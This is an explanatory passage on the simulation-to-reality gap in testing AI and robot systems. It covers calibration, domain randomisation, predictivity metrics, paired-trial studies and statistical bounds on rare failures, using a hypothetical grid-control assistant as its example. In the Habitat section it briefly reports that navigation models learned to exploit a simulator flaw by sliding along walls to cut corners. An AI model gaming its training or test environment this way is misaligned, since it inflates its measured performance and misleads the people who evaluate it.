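Roboticists use the term system identification for the calibration described earlier, in which engineers fit a simulator's parameters to measurements. It assumes that the model has the right form, that the measurements cover the conditions of use and that the parameters then stay the same. The last assumption fails within minutes for a racing car, because its tyres' grip changes with temperature.

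Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that the estimates may also be valid for only one simulator. In the example of the two parallel lines, the engineers adjusted the reactance ratio to 1.5 in a model that ignores losses. The adjusted ratio may partly compensate for the missing losses. If so, it would be wrong in a simulator that calculates them.

If the form of the model is wrong, engineers can train a neural network to predict the simulator's remaining error and add the correction to its output. Aljalbout and colleagues describe such residual models for fast drones and soft robot arms. This approach relies on the error following the same pattern in situations without measurements. An optimiser can also exploit mistakes in the correction, as it can those in the simulator.

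It therefore helps to measure the real system in the states a trained policy will lead it into. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) tests this idea on a toy problem where an agent must pass through a small gap in a wall in complex winds. The simulator first learns from random movements. A second program, the critic, then finds where the simulator is deficient, and later rounds of learning concentrate on the gap in the wall. For the grid assistant, this would mean measuring substation 2 before relying on action D.

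Domain randomisation takes another approach. Instead of looking for the correct parameters, developers train the policy on many simulators with different ones. If ξ stands for the parameters, training looks for the policy with the highest average score over their assumed distribution:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\pi, \xi)\big]$$

Training on varied simulators assumes that the developers vary the right parameters and that the real values lie within the chosen range. Muratore and colleagues make this assumption explicit by treating the real system as another draw from the same distribution. Training on more sampled simulators then reduces the optimisation bias, but only relative to the average over that distribution. If the real grid lies outside the distribution, sampling more simulators does not help.

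Suppose the developers vary the reactance ratio *r* between 1.4 and 1.6, and the assistant learns to hold the total flow on the two lines at 450 MW. Line 1 then carries at most 277 MW, below its limit of 280 MW, and the assistant succeeds over the whole range. Later, engineers replace equipment on line 2 and the ratio becomes 1.8. At the same total flow, line 1 now carries 289 MW, which exceeds its limit. The assistant's perfect record in simulation was no evidence that it would succeed at this ratio, because the simulation only covered ratios up to 1.6.

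The developers could choose a wider range, but the operator would lose capacity. To keep line 1 within its limit for every ratio from 1.4 to 1.6, the assistant can allow a total of up to 455 MW. For every ratio from 1 to 3, it can allow only 373 MW, so the operator gives up 82 MW to guard against ratios that may never occur. Maghsoumi and Fallah mention the same risk of overcautious policies in racing.

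Even the wider range of *r* covers only one cause of failure. It doesn't include a stuck switch, a frozen meter or a neighbour who pushes the power back. The assistant might happen to cope with these, but success over a randomised range is evidence only about the causes the developers varied and the values they included. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) describes methods that train for the worst case instead of the average among "unknown-but-bounded" shifts, but someone still has to choose the bound.

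Adaptation uses real data to adjust the policy or the simulator after initial training. Some policies adapt while they run by inferring current conditions from recent observations. They usually learn to do this in a randomised simulator, so they are trained only on the variations it contained. Other methods continue training on data from the real system. This assumes that the further training does not degrade behaviour that was already good, and that enough relevant data exist. For example, if a grid control room has ten overloads a day, with two lines out of service in 1% of them, it would collect about 36 two-line cases in a year.

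Singh's experiments show that adaptation can make a simulator worse for training policies. Singh took a published neural-network simulator of the same robot, which had already produced policies that could walk, and trained 18 copies of it a little further on data from a hand-built physics model. The physics model stood in for reality, and Singh also tested the policies in it. All 18 copies predicted better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed. Twenty further training steps were enough to cause this. A smaller prediction error is therefore not sufficient evidence that adaptation has worked. The experiments covered only one robot with one gait on flat ground, and used no hardware, so they don't show how often adaptation fails in this way.

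### What studies of driving systems measure

The literature on the reality gap in automated driving is large, and most of it is about reducing the gap. In May 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched the Scopus database for English-language work since 2018 on the gap in testing automated driving and found 4,195 publications. They removed 1,009 from venues whose peer review they could not verify, screened the rest and kept 235.

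Of the 235 studies, 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap and 132 measure it, with 76 doing both. The team also recorded what each study measured and grouped most of the metrics into four families:

| Family of metrics | Examples | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and perception | Detection accuracy, similarity of images | 107 |
| Driving behaviour | Speed, path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics | Acceleration, steering | 37 |
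| Safety outcomes | Collisions, time to collision, pass or fail | 34 |

Only 61 studies used metrics from at least two of these families, nine from at least three, and three from all four.

About three times as many studies report how well simulated sensor data or perception match a reference as report any safety outcome. Of the 34 studies with safety outcomes, 26 report collision rates and only eight report how often the system passed or had to hand over control. The literature therefore contains relatively little direct evidence of how often simulation produces false clearances.

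The 34 studies are those that reported a safety metric, whether or not they compared matched runs, so 34 is not the number that checked whether simulated and real verdicts agree. The 61 studies with several families of metrics did not necessarily trace an error from the sensor through the car's behaviour to the verdict, and Lambertenghi and colleagues state that they cannot tell from their data how many did. Using only one family does not make a study weak, since research on how rain affects a laser scanner, for example, may need only sensor metrics.

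The 76% likewise classifies studies by what they aimed to do, whether or not they succeeded. Fifteen of the studies that only try to reduce the gap do not substantively evaluate whether they did. The counts also do not measure the size of the gap. They cover publications, some of which may reuse the same methods and data, and leave out unpublished industrial work. Only one reviewer checked each paper in the main round of screening, so a different team might have kept a somewhat different set.

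The team most wants to know which discrepancies between simulation and reality change a test's verdict. More realistic images may not change a car's behaviour at all, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure when the car is close to its braking threshold. The team calls for collections of paired trials, in which researchers run the same case once in simulation and once in reality and report all four combinations of pass and fail.

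## Whether results in simulation predict results in reality

Predictivity is how well results in simulation forecast results in reality. Engineers measure it with paired trials. A simulator can be accurate in some respects but not others. It may rank several systems correctly (ranking agreement), give the correct success rate for each system (rate agreement), or correctly predict whether a system passes or fails in each individual case (verdict agreement).

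### Ranking, rates and verdicts

Suppose the developers have four versions of the grid assistant. They run each version on the same 100 overloads, once in Grid2Op and once on a real grid:

| Version | Failures in simulation | Failures in reality | False clearances | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 13 | 11 | 1 |

Simulation and reality rank the versions in the same order, from A as best to D as worst, but every simulated failure rate is wrong. The simulator found only 2 of version D's 13 real failures, even though simulation and reality gave the same verdict in 88 of 100 cases. In 86 of those 88 cases, D passed both times. When failures are uncommon, overall agreement can be high even if the simulator misses most of them, so testers need to report false clearances separately.

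Developers who can try only one version on the real grid can rely on the simulated ranking, which correctly places A first. The ranking doesn't show whether A is good enough. At ten overloads a day, A's real failure rate of 4% means about 146 failures a year, while its simulated rate implies none. Deciding whether a system meets a target, or does better than human operators, requires simulated failure rates that agree with real ones.

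When people act on individual simulation results, it matters whether simulation and reality agree on which cases pass and which fail. For example, a control room might simulate each of an AI system's recommendations and carry out only those that pass. Its operators would need to know which recommendations will fail, and they could not learn this from an accurate average.

If simulation and reality give the same verdict on every case, they also give the same rates on those cases. If the rates match for every version of the system, the ranking of the versions matches too. The reverse does not hold, so agreement on ranking is the weakest evidence that simulation predicts reality.

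Most studies report a correlation coefficient. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the results lie to a rising straight line, with a maximum of 1. It is 1 for the four versions above because the number of real failures is 4 plus 3 times the number of simulated ones. The simulated success rates can therefore all be wrong even when the correlation is perfect. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, a 2025 study of a surgical robot, measures this error separately with the mean bias error, the average of simulated minus real success rates. In the example it is 7 percentage points.

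*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that Spearman's coefficient ignores how much a ranking mistake matters, because it uses only the order of the results. Swapping two versions that succeed in 96% and 95% of real cases does little harm, but swapping versions at 96% and 60% could lead developers to choose a much worse one. Another measure, mean maximum rank violation, weights each mistake by the difference in their real performance.

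### Matched rooms for a navigating robot

In an early study, *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested whether the methods that do best in a simulated competition also work best on a robot. They examined Habitat, the simulator used for a 2019 navigation challenge. The task was to drive to a point, given its distance and direction, and stop within 20 centimetres of it.

The team trained nine navigation models in the Habitat simulator, with different sensors and simulator settings. They then set up cardboard obstacles in three arrangements in a real room of 6.5 by 10 metres, and imported a 3D scan of each arrangement into Habitat. Each model drove five routes three times in each arrangement, for a total of 405 real runs on a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot and 405 simulated runs with the same starting points and goals. The real runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated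 ones took less than a minute.

The team used Pearson's coefficient to compare the models' average results. They looked at the success rate and at a score called SPL, which also rewards short routes:

| | Original simulator | Changed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of models in the wrong order by SPL, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

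In the original simulator, all but one of the models succeeded in nearly every run, although their success rates on the real robot varied widely. One cause was that Habitat let the simulated robot slide along a wall after hitting it, while the real robot stopped when its bump sensors touched anything. The models had learned to exploit the sliding by steering into obstacles to cut corners. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through a wall, so some routes scored as shorter than the shortest possible route.

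To improve the simulator, Kadian and colleagues tried it with sliding on and off and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The correlation between simulated and real results was highest with no sliding and no random error, so they kept those settings. They suggest that their model of movement errors may not have matched the real robot.

The improved correlations are partly a product of this choice, because the team selected the settings using the same real runs it then used to calculate 0.844 and 0.875. These figures therefore come from calibration, not an independent test. The sample is also small, with only nine models. If they are treated as a random sample, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18, and 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844. Still, sliding was a real error with a known cause, so the whole improvement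 is unlikely to be luck.

After the change, the simulator was better at comparing models, but its absolute scores still did not accurately predict how well a given model would do in reality. Averaged over the nine models, SPL was 0.67 in the original simulator, 0.52 in the changed simulator and 0.57 in reality, so the change replaced an overestimate with a smaller underestimate. One model scored 0.44 in the changed simulator and 0.58 on the robot.

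### Correlations in recent robot studies

Recent studies report much higher correlations, often using world models instead of hand-written simulators. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight robot policies in a world model and compared the results with those on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots. Pearson's coefficient was 0.989 and Spearman's was 0.970. The correlation rose with the number of trials. The evaluation took 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

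Success rates predicted in simulation can also be close to real ones. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), they differed by an average of 2.41 percentage points, and the only ranking error was a predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by a single success. An error of that size is small for robots that fail often, but it would be about 80 times the 0.03% upper limit on failure probability that the grid assistant's simulated record supports.

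*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that policies' scores in the simulator correlated strongly with their scores in reality on four tasks, but were slightly higher. The researchers argue that the simulator is still useful for choosing between policies, because a policy that does much better there will probably do better on a robot too.

In that study, researchers tested each policy from 20 starting positions per task, which is too few to measure its success rate precisely. If a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 56% to 94%. The researchers also drew the starting positions from the simulator's training distribution, so the results don't show how well the simulator would handle unfamiliar ones.

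The real-world check is sometimes much smaller. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared simulation with reality on one task, putting a carrot on a plate, with three policies. Two succeeded in both settings and one failed in both. Picking one policy at random to fail would have matched the real result one time in three. The researchers explain that recreating real scenes exactly is very difficult, and that they built their simulator to avoid this work.

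A high correlation is also easier to obtain when the systems differ widely. A simulator that can distinguish a robot that succeeds in 90% of trials from one that succeeds in 20% may not be able to distinguish a 90% success rate from 91%. Developers often have to compare such similar systems late in a project, when all the remaining versions are good.

### SimVerity and matched smart-home trials

None of these correlations shows whether a particular pass in simulation would also be a pass in reality. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, calls this property outcome preservation. When no real run is available, people sometimes watch a simulated run and judge whether the real one would have ended the same way, but their judgements are still opinions.

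In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared simulation with reality directly by running the same commands and checks in SimuHome, a smart-home simulator, and in a real home with smart lights and sensors. A camera recorded what the real lights did. Before each session, the team tested whether the camera could tell if a light was on or off in the current daylight. If it couldn't, or if a measurement was missing, they recorded no verdict, so that missing evidence could not count as agreement between the simulator and the home.

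The main comparison had 240 light trials, and all of them passed in SimuHome. The number that failed in the real home depended on what the check measured:

| What the check measured | Real failures in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| Whether the command had completed, read when the software returned | 240 |
| The state of the light according to the software | 20 |
| The light itself, as the camera saw it at the time of the check | 42 |
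| The light itself, after it had settled | 0 |

The 42 brief failures that the camera detected occurred when the check ran a fraction of a second after a command to turn off a light, while the light was still on. A test that waited for the light to go out would have missed all of them.

The team chose lights because their failures are harmless. A quarter-second delay in a lamp going out doesn't matter, but it could for an AI agent that turns off a heater, checks immediately and moves on to its next task. The grid assistant could make a similar mistake if it recommended opening a connection and then read the flow before the meter had updated. The meter would still show the overload, and the assistant might recommend a second, unnecessary action.

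The 42 failures amount to 17.5% of the trials, but this is not the failure rate of smart lights in ordinary use, because the team deliberately included very short delays. Even if the 240 trials in the last row were independent, their zero failures would be compatible with a failure probability of up to about 1.2%, by the zero-failure bound.

Zhan and colleagues repeated part of the work with AI agents that chose their own actions. One agent followed the intended scenario in all 32 physical trials, and the camera recorded false clearances in 12 of them. Other agents sometimes took different actions or none at all. In simulator tests, two of them matched the intended scenario in only 52–88% of runs. One of these two matched every scenario after the team changed its language model and the service that ran it. A run that departs from the scenario has no counterpart for comparison, so the tester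 has to report how many such runs there were.

### Predicting false clearances

The team also tried to predict which passes would fail in the real home. They divided 1,070 pairs of verdicts from nine earlier sessions into classes, according to what the check measured, the kind of action and the chain of devices involved. If *k* of the *n* passes in a class had failed in reality, the estimated risk for that class was

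$$\hat r = \frac{k + \tfrac12}{n + 1}$$

The added terms keep the estimate away from 0 and 1 when there is little data. For example, with no failures in ten passes, the estimated risk is 4.5%.

The team then locked these estimates and tested them on a door sensor that controlled a lamp, a chain of devices whose physical behaviour they had not measured. The passes in this test came from the home's real control software running with virtual devices, so the test shows whether the method can predict what goes wrong when physical devices replace virtual ones. This is a smaller step than going from SimuHome to a real home.

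The predictions were scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass), so lower is better. In the later sessions, 31 of 96 passes failed according to the camera. A forecaster who trusted every pass, giving each a 1% risk of failure, would score (31 × 0.99² + 65 × 0.01²)/96 ≈ 0.317.

| Prediction method | First 3 sessions (36 trials) | Later 8 sessions (96 trials) |
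|---|---|---|
| Trust every pass | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Use failure rates for the chain of devices and the delay | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Look up past delays for each device and action | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| SimVerity's risk estimates | 0.111 | 0.088 |

SimVerity's estimates did better than trusting every pass, and they beat the method in the second row in all 11 sessions. But the simple lookup did best in seven of the eight later sessions, when the team used curtains to control the light. Zhan and colleagues suggest that memorising past delays works best under constant conditions, while their own method may work better when conditions change. Three sessions in natural light are too few to settle this.

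The eight later sessions also provide less evidence than one would expect from eight sessions, because all of them took place on one day in one home, and six produced identical results in all twelve trials. They show that the pattern was repeatable there, but provide little evidence about other homes.

The team ran 200 trials of a simpler version of the comparison in an office and a second home, and found no false clearances among the checks they could make. The devices at those sites confirmed a change before the software reported it, so the software could not report a light as off too early. The cameras there could not measure fractions of a second, so they might have missed brief failures like those the first camera recorded. The same pass in simulation can therefore be more or less trustworthy depending on the building's equipment.

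### Why a second simulator may not help

Developers who cannot run real trials might use a second simulator as an independent check. Zhan and colleagues tested this with S5-HES, another smart-home simulator, on 160 of the cases for which they already had physical results. The two simulators gave the same result in every case for which both could produce one.

S5-HES simulates time in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it could not be used to check the 40 cases with a delay of 0.05 seconds. Of the 160 cases that passed in SimuHome, the camera recorded failures in 30 (18.75%). Of the 120 that passed in both simulators, it recorded failures in 21 (17.5%). The rate fell slightly only because the cases with the shortest delay were excluded.

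Two simulators can share a blind spot even if different people wrote them, because both may leave out the same part of reality. If neither represents the time a lamp takes to go dark, neither can show a lamp that is still lit after the command. The chance that both miss a real failure is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A misses})$$

If two simulators, A and B, each miss 10% of real failures and their errors are independent, only 1% of failures are missed by both. If B misses every failure that A misses, the figure stays at 10%, because B catches none of the failures that A misses.

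It is hard to build an independent second simulator for the grid assistant. Another power-flow program would probably use the same database of lines, including any wrong reactance in it. It might also apply each recommendation instantly and leave out busbar faults, because these are common simplifications. Rewriting the program from scratch would not remove these shared errors.

A second simulator can still expose some mistakes. If two programs give different flows for the same case, at least one is wrong, and engineers can investigate. Agreement is harder to interpret because both could be wrong. To find out how strongly agreement suggests that the results are right, the developers would need to find real cases in which the first simulator was wrong and check whether the second was wrong too.

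### Systems that went on to physical operation

Several systems trained in simulation have performed difficult tasks in the real world. OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019). A drone called Swift raced against three human champions (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). A newer drone system won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, *MonoRace*, 2026).

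| System | Real trials | Result | Real data used before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand, best policy | 10 with a cube that reported its own face angles | 2 full scrambles (20%), 6 half scrambles (60%) | Recorded joint movements, to calibrate the simulated hand |
| The same policy, with cameras reading the faces | 10 | No full scrambles, 2 half scrambles (20%) | As above |
| Swift | 25 races | 15 wins (60%) | About 50 seconds of flight on the track to correct the simulator, and other flight data to model the aerodynamics |
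| MonoRace, most reliable network | 43 flights | 88.4% completed | Labelled real images, one for every seven synthetic ones, and flight data to adjust the camera calibration |
| MonoRace, winner of the time trial | 7 flights | 5 completed | As above |

(The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is equivalent to solving a scrambled one.)

None of the three teams relied on simulation alone. The hand's developers came closest. They trained its control policy and vision network entirely on simulated data, but used measurements of the real hand to improve the simulator. Swift's developers write that training purely in simulation leads to poor performance on hardware unless the differences between simulation and reality are reduced. They recorded three flights on the race track, modelled the errors in the drone's sensing and movement, and trained the policy further in the corrected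 simulator.

The team also tested the hand on an easier task, both in simulation and in reality. It had to turn a block to one target position after another, up to 50 times without dropping it. Each policy had 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones. One policy, trained with hand-chosen variations in the simulator, averaged 42.5 successes in simulation and 2.7 in reality. Another, trained with a much wider range of automatically chosen variations, averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 in reality. The simulated scores ranked the two policies in the wrong order and greatly overestimated both. The simulated test used the hand-chosen variations, so it probably favoured the policy trained with them.

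Akkaya and colleagues also retested a policy from their earlier work. It had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, but averaged only 4.0 in the retest. They presume the result fell because the physical set-up and the simulator had changed since the first test. A reliability figure for the first set-up would have been badly wrong for the second, even though the policy was the same.

Simulation predicted MonoRace's completion times much better than its crash rates. The team ran each network 100 times in simulation, randomly varying the drone's properties by up to 30%. Real completion times closely matched the simulated averages. All the networks completed about 90% of their simulated flights, but the one that won the time trial completed five of seven real ones. Bahnam and colleagues explain that errors in the drone's vision-based estimate of its position sometimes caused real crashes,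 and that the simulator did not model these errors accurately.

The drone's two crashes happened because sharp manoeuvres produced forces and vibration beyond the accelerometer's limit of 16 g, and the faulty readings corrupted the drone's estimate of its motion. In other flights, a camera cable moved under high thrust, and electrical interference damaged the images.

### Feasibility and reliability

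A single success can show that a task is feasible. In the cube experiments, a hand trained on simulated data completed two full scrambles of a real cube in ten trials, a feat that could reasonably have been doubted beforehand. Ten trials still leave the success rate very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 3% to 56%. When cameras had to read the cube's faces, no full scramble succeeded, and the upper limit on the success rate is about 26%.

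The drone races are strong evidence of feasibility because the teams could not control all the conditions. In Abu Dhabi, the organisers supplied the drones, designed the track and banned outside tracking systems. But race results are an imperfect measure of reliability, because Swift could win when its opponent crashed or lose without making an error. Of Swift's ten defeats, four followed a collision with the opponent and four a collision with a gate, and in the other two it was slower. The published results for the final of the Abu Dhabi contest between humans and AI give no finishing time for either side.

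The test conditions were also narrow. Swift raced on the track where its developers had collected their flight data, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that it can fail if a change in lighting alters the track's appearance. MonoRace's networks showed a trade-off between speed and reliability, so the success rate of the most reliable network does not apply to the faster ones. If that network's 43 flights were independent, they are consistent with a success rate of roughly 75% to 96%. This range may be slightly optimistic as a forecast, because the network was the most reliable of several. However, Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of its failures to development work or hardware, problems that a finished product might avoid.

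Repairs during testing make the results harder to interpret. After the accelerometer crashes, the MonoRace team changed the software to use predicted accelerations when the sensor reached its limit. The next three flights with the winning network succeeded. The change addressed a known cause, and the team showed that the revised software would have tracked the drone correctly in the recorded crashes. But three successes alone are compatible with a failure probability of up to 63%.

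A demonstration of the grid assistant would have the same limits. If it cleared five real overloads in front of the operator's engineers, they would know that it could read real measurements and recommend actions that worked, but they still could not rule out a failure probability of 45%. Lowering that figure to 1% through real trials alone would take about 300 cases without a failure, or a month of overloads at ten a day.

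## Combining many simulated runs with a few real trials

Developers with a few real trials usually also have thousands of simulated runs. The simulated runs may be biased, and the real trials are too few to give a precise success rate. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference combines the two. It uses paired trials, each run both in simulation and in reality, to measure the simulator's average error, then corrects the simulated success rate by that amount.

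### The estimate and its uncertainty

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine-learning predictions. For averages, it closely resembles a formula that survey statisticians already used. In one example, the method reduced the number of hand-labelled images needed to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms from 449 to 189.

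With a simulator, the simulated outcome takes the place of the prediction. Let f be 1 if a case passes in simulation and 0 if it fails, and let Y be the same for reality. The developers run N cases in simulation only, and another n cases as paired trials. The estimated real success rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)$$

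The first term is the simulated success rate. The second, called the rectifier, is the average real result minus the average simulated result in the paired trials. If the simulator is too optimistic, the rectifier is negative and lowers the estimate. The estimate is correct on average however poor the simulator is, provided that both sets of cases come from the same operational profile and nobody used the paired trials to adjust the simulator.

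The variance of the estimate, the square of its standard error, is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2(f)}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2(Y-f)}{n}$$

More simulated runs shrink only the first part. The second part depends on the number of real trials and on how often simulated and real results differ in individual cases.

Suppose that an early version of the grid assistant succeeds in 90% of 2,000 simulated runs. The developers then run 50 paired trials:

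| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 37 | 9 |
| Fails in simulation | 1 | 3 |

Simulation succeeds 46 times and reality 38 times, so the rectifier is (38 − 46)/50 = −0.16 and the estimate is 90% − 16% = 74%. The simulated outcomes have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The differences Y − f are −1 in nine pairs, +1 in one and 0 in the rest, which gives a variance of 10/50 − 0.16² = 0.1744. The standard error is therefore

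$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{2000} + \frac{0.1744}{50}} \approx 0.059$$

or 5.9 percentage points. The 50 real trials alone give a success rate of 76% with a standard error of 6.0 points, so the 2,000 simulated runs were worth fewer than two extra real trials. A million more would hardly help, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs.

The correction still matters for anyone who would otherwise have trusted the simulator. The 2,000 simulated runs alone would give a success rate of 90%, plus or minus 1.3 points, and that narrow interval probably misses the real success rate. When Angelopoulos and colleagues treated predictions as if they were measurements, the resulting interval missed the true value in every one of their applications.

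Better agreement between simulation and reality would lower the standard error. If the system succeeded in both in 38 of the 50 trials, and the two results differed in only two trials, once in each direction, the standard error would be 3.0 points. Matching that with real trials alone would take about 205 of them.

### Giving the simulator less weight

*PPI++* (2023) refines this method by multiplying the simulator's contribution by a factor λ. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. The best value depends on the correlation between simulated and real outcomes, which developers have to estimate from the paired trials. In the example, the correlation is 0.35 and the best λ is about 0.54. This lowers the standard error to 5.7 points, about the same effect as adding seven real trials.

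That figure leaves out the error from estimating λ from only 50 pairs. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the refinement is guaranteed to improve on real data alone only for large samples, although its developers wrote that it always would. With few pairs, a badly estimated λ can make the result worse than ignoring the simulator. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. This threshold is 0.14 for 50 pairs and 0.35 for 10, so ten pairs would be too few to gain anything at the correlation in the example. Pass and fail results are not normally distributed, so these thresholds are only a guide. The method is most attractive when real trials are scarce, which is also when developers know least about whether the simulator is good enough to use.

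### Tests on robot arms

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to robot policy evaluation in a method called SureSim (*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*). In their experiments, a robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a plate or in a box. The team collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. The simulation-only runs used up to about 2,100 other 3D models from an existing library.

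They tested two control programs. One had learned from 200 demonstrations with a tomato, and the team wanted to know how well it handled other things. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they had trained further on seven objects. Scores ran from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. Each test used 60 paired trials:

| | Extra simulations | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
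|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato program | 700 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 2,100 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | 2,100 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato program, the width of the 90% confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.160. Interval width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so real trials alone would have needed about 82 objects to match this. The simple variance formula gives more than 100. Part of the difference is probably due to SureSim's more cautious intervals, which are valid for small samples. Each trial was the average of five real runs with one object, so the 60 trials took 300 runs of the arm.

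In the last row, π0 scored 98% on the real arm, so there was very little variation for the simulator to predict, and the simulator's mistakes added noise. By the variance formula, the plain method would have had a standard error of at least 2.2 points, compared with 1.5 for the real trials alone. Developers of a safety system should expect to face the same problem, because they will want to test a version that hardly ever fails.

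SureSim's guarantee requires the paired objects and the extra simulated objects to come from the same distribution, but here they came from different collections. In the test with four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra objects. The corrected estimate of its real score is therefore about 0.78, although the real trials averaged 0.825. Chance may explain some of the difference, but if the extra objects were harder, the estimate is too low for the objects the team had in mind. Badithela and colleagues explain that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

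Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, checked the same method against a larger number of real runs. A robot arm had to grasp a block shaped like the letter E. For each of two programs, the team ran 1,000 simulations, three separate sets of 20 paired trials and 300 more real runs as a reference:

| | Real trials alone, three sets | With simulation, three sets | 300 real runs |
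|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

The corrected estimates varied less and their largest error was smaller, but three sets are too few to measure the variation well. The sets also shared the same 1,000 simulations, so any error in the simulated average would have shifted all three estimates together without increasing the variation between them.

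The largest reduction in real trials comes from a driving study. *Sim2Val* (2025) used a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives to estimate how close a car came, on average, to other vehicles at intersections. Simulated and real distances had a correlation of 0.995, and 138 paired episodes gave an estimate as precise as 807 real episodes alone would have. The close agreement is less surprising because the simulator started from recordings of the same drives, and an average distance is weak evidence about rare collisions.

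### Why simulated passes cannot rule out rare failures

Suppose the final version of the grid assistant, which had no failures in 10,000 simulated cases, clears all 60 real overloads in a trial. It also clears the same 60 cases in simulation. The simulated and real outcomes never differ, so the formula for prediction-powered inference gives a failure rate of 0% with a standard error of 0. This would mean certainty after 60 trials, which is absurd. The formula gives this result because it estimates the variance from observed failures and disagreements, and here there are none.

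A safer calculation starts from the fact that every real failure either fails in simulation too or is a false clearance:

$$P(\text{real failure}) \;\le\; P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{false clearance})$$

The 10,000 simulated cases limit the first probability to 0.03%. Only the 60 paired trials provide evidence about the second, and the zero-failure bound limits it to 4.9%. But the 60 real successes limit the real failure probability to 4.9% without any simulation. Adding the two limits gives a slightly worse result, because each has a 5% chance of being wrong. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, the developers would have to calculate each limit at a higher confidence level, which raises the total to 6.0%.

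Two hypothetical grids show why. The assistant never fails on the first, but fails in 4% of cases on the second because of frozen meters, which the simulator leaves out. The simulated record is the same for both grids, whether it contains 10,000 cases or 10 billion, so it can't help determine which grid is the real one. The 60 real trials can help, but only weakly, because the assistant would pass all 60 on the second grid about 9% of the time.

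At ten overloads a day, it would take nearly three years to reach the simulated limit of 0.03% through real trials alone.

### Assumptions that could lower the limit

The simulated passes are stronger evidence if the developers can justify a further assumption about false clearances. The strongest such assumption is that the simulator is exact, which means there are no false clearances and the limit of 0.03% applies directly to the real grid. A single false clearance would refute it. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) derives limits on a robot's failure probability from this assumption, but states that it never holds exactly. The paper also derives limits that allow for a gap of known size between simulation and reality.

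A more modest assumption is that the simulator reproduces at least half of all real failures. The real failure probability is then at most twice the simulated one, or 0.06%. To test this assumption, the developers could collect real failures and replay them in the simulator. If it reproduced five out of five, they could reject a share below one half with 95% confidence, because 0.5⁵ is about 3%. The assistant has no real failures yet, so they would have to use failures of earlier versions. The test would then probably overstate the share for the final version, because developers find and remove the failures that the simulator shows, and those that remain are disproportionately ones it can't show.

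The developers could instead assume a limit on the simulator's error, such as that the real load is never more than five points above the simulated one. Every case that ends below 95% in simulation would then be a real pass. Paired trials give more information about this limit than about pass and fail, because each one measures the size of an error. But if the largest error in 60 trials is three points, the developers can conclude only that at most 4.9% of future cases will have an error above three points, again with 95% confidence. They can get a much smaller figure by assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of one point, an error above five points would then occur less than once in a million cases. A rare large error, such as the eleven-point error in the earlier switching example, would break that assumption.

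The developers can test this assumption without the assistant by comparing the simulator with the grid operator's records of past switching. But those records leave out unfamiliar arrangements and any errors caused by the assistant's own timing.

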